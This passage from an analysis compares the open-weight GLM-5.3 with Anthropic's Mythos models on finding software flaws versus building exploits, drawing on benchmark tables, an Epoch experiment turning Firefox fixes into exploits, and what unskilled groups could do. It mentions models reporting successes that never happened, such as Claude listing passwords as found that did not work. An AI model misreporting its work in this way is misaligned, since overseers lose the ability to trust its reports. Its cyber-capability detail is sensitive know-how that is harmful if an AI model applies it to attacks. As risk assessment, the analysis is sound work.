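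Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains. The tests behind earlier headlines that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos mostly measured the ability to find flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* judged that they did not show the two models were equally good at building exploits. Mythos Preview had worried Anthropic because it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

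Zhipu's own results for GLM-5.3 show the same division. The results in the table come from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* and eWeek.

| Test | Skill | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and verifying flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Building exploits | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

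GLM-5.3 finished 105 of the ExploitGym tasks in the first two hours, and tripling the time added only 25 more. Mythos 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 could be well behind Mythos 5 and still level with Mythos Preview. These results therefore don't contradict the committees.

Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months is just as hard to apply, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from the date of the estimate gives a period that includes Mythos Preview. Epoch's Firefox experiment is more direct. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. These were complete exploits of real software, although a fix reveals where the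 flaw is, which removes much of the work.

A month before GLM-5.3, no open-weight model came close to the leading models at building exploits. Kimi K3 performed significantly below them in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most severe result, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 had still outperformed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3 must have improved a great deal on its predecessor if it reached the level of Mythos Preview.

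GLM-5.3 may well match Mythos Preview on some kinds of exploit, but there isn't enough public evidence to call the two equal. The developer that called them "comparable" probably competes with Zhipu, and the word could mean a similar score on one test or similar performance on most tests. The committees also cite NIST's description of GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, which is a safer claim.

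If Zhipu's model matches Anthropic's at hacking, distillation alone is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview generally, so a copier would have had trouble collecting its answers, and filters on Fable 5 blocked many requests about hacking. Writing exploits is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works. However the model was made, Zhipu published the finished version, so its users did not have to copy it.

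### What a group without experts can do

A group with little technical skill can use an open-weight model to write convincing messages in a foreign language, adapt existing malware and run a published attack tool against many targets. In a related case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a seller used Claude to produce ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200, though they seemed unable to write the difficult parts alone. The seller had not copied Claude, and Anthropic banned their account, but the company could not have stopped someone who had downloaded a model of similar ability.

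The same group would find a defended network much harder. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh of 32 steps and then got stuck, even though the network had no defenders and raised no alarms. An expert might see why and give it a hint, but a novice might not notice that anything had gone wrong, because models also produce reports of successes that never happened. In the 2025 campaign against 30 organisations, some of the passwords that Claude listed as found did not work.

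Epoch's $1,000 Firefox exploits may be the most worrying result for ordinary users, because an attacker could use them against people who have not yet received the update. But Epoch's researchers knew which fixes to choose, how to set up the test and how to confirm that the exploit worked. A group without that knowledge would also have to deliver the exploit to its victims, avoid detection and make money from the access. Another expert told Axios that much of the malware AI had produced was "just [not] that good", and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted.
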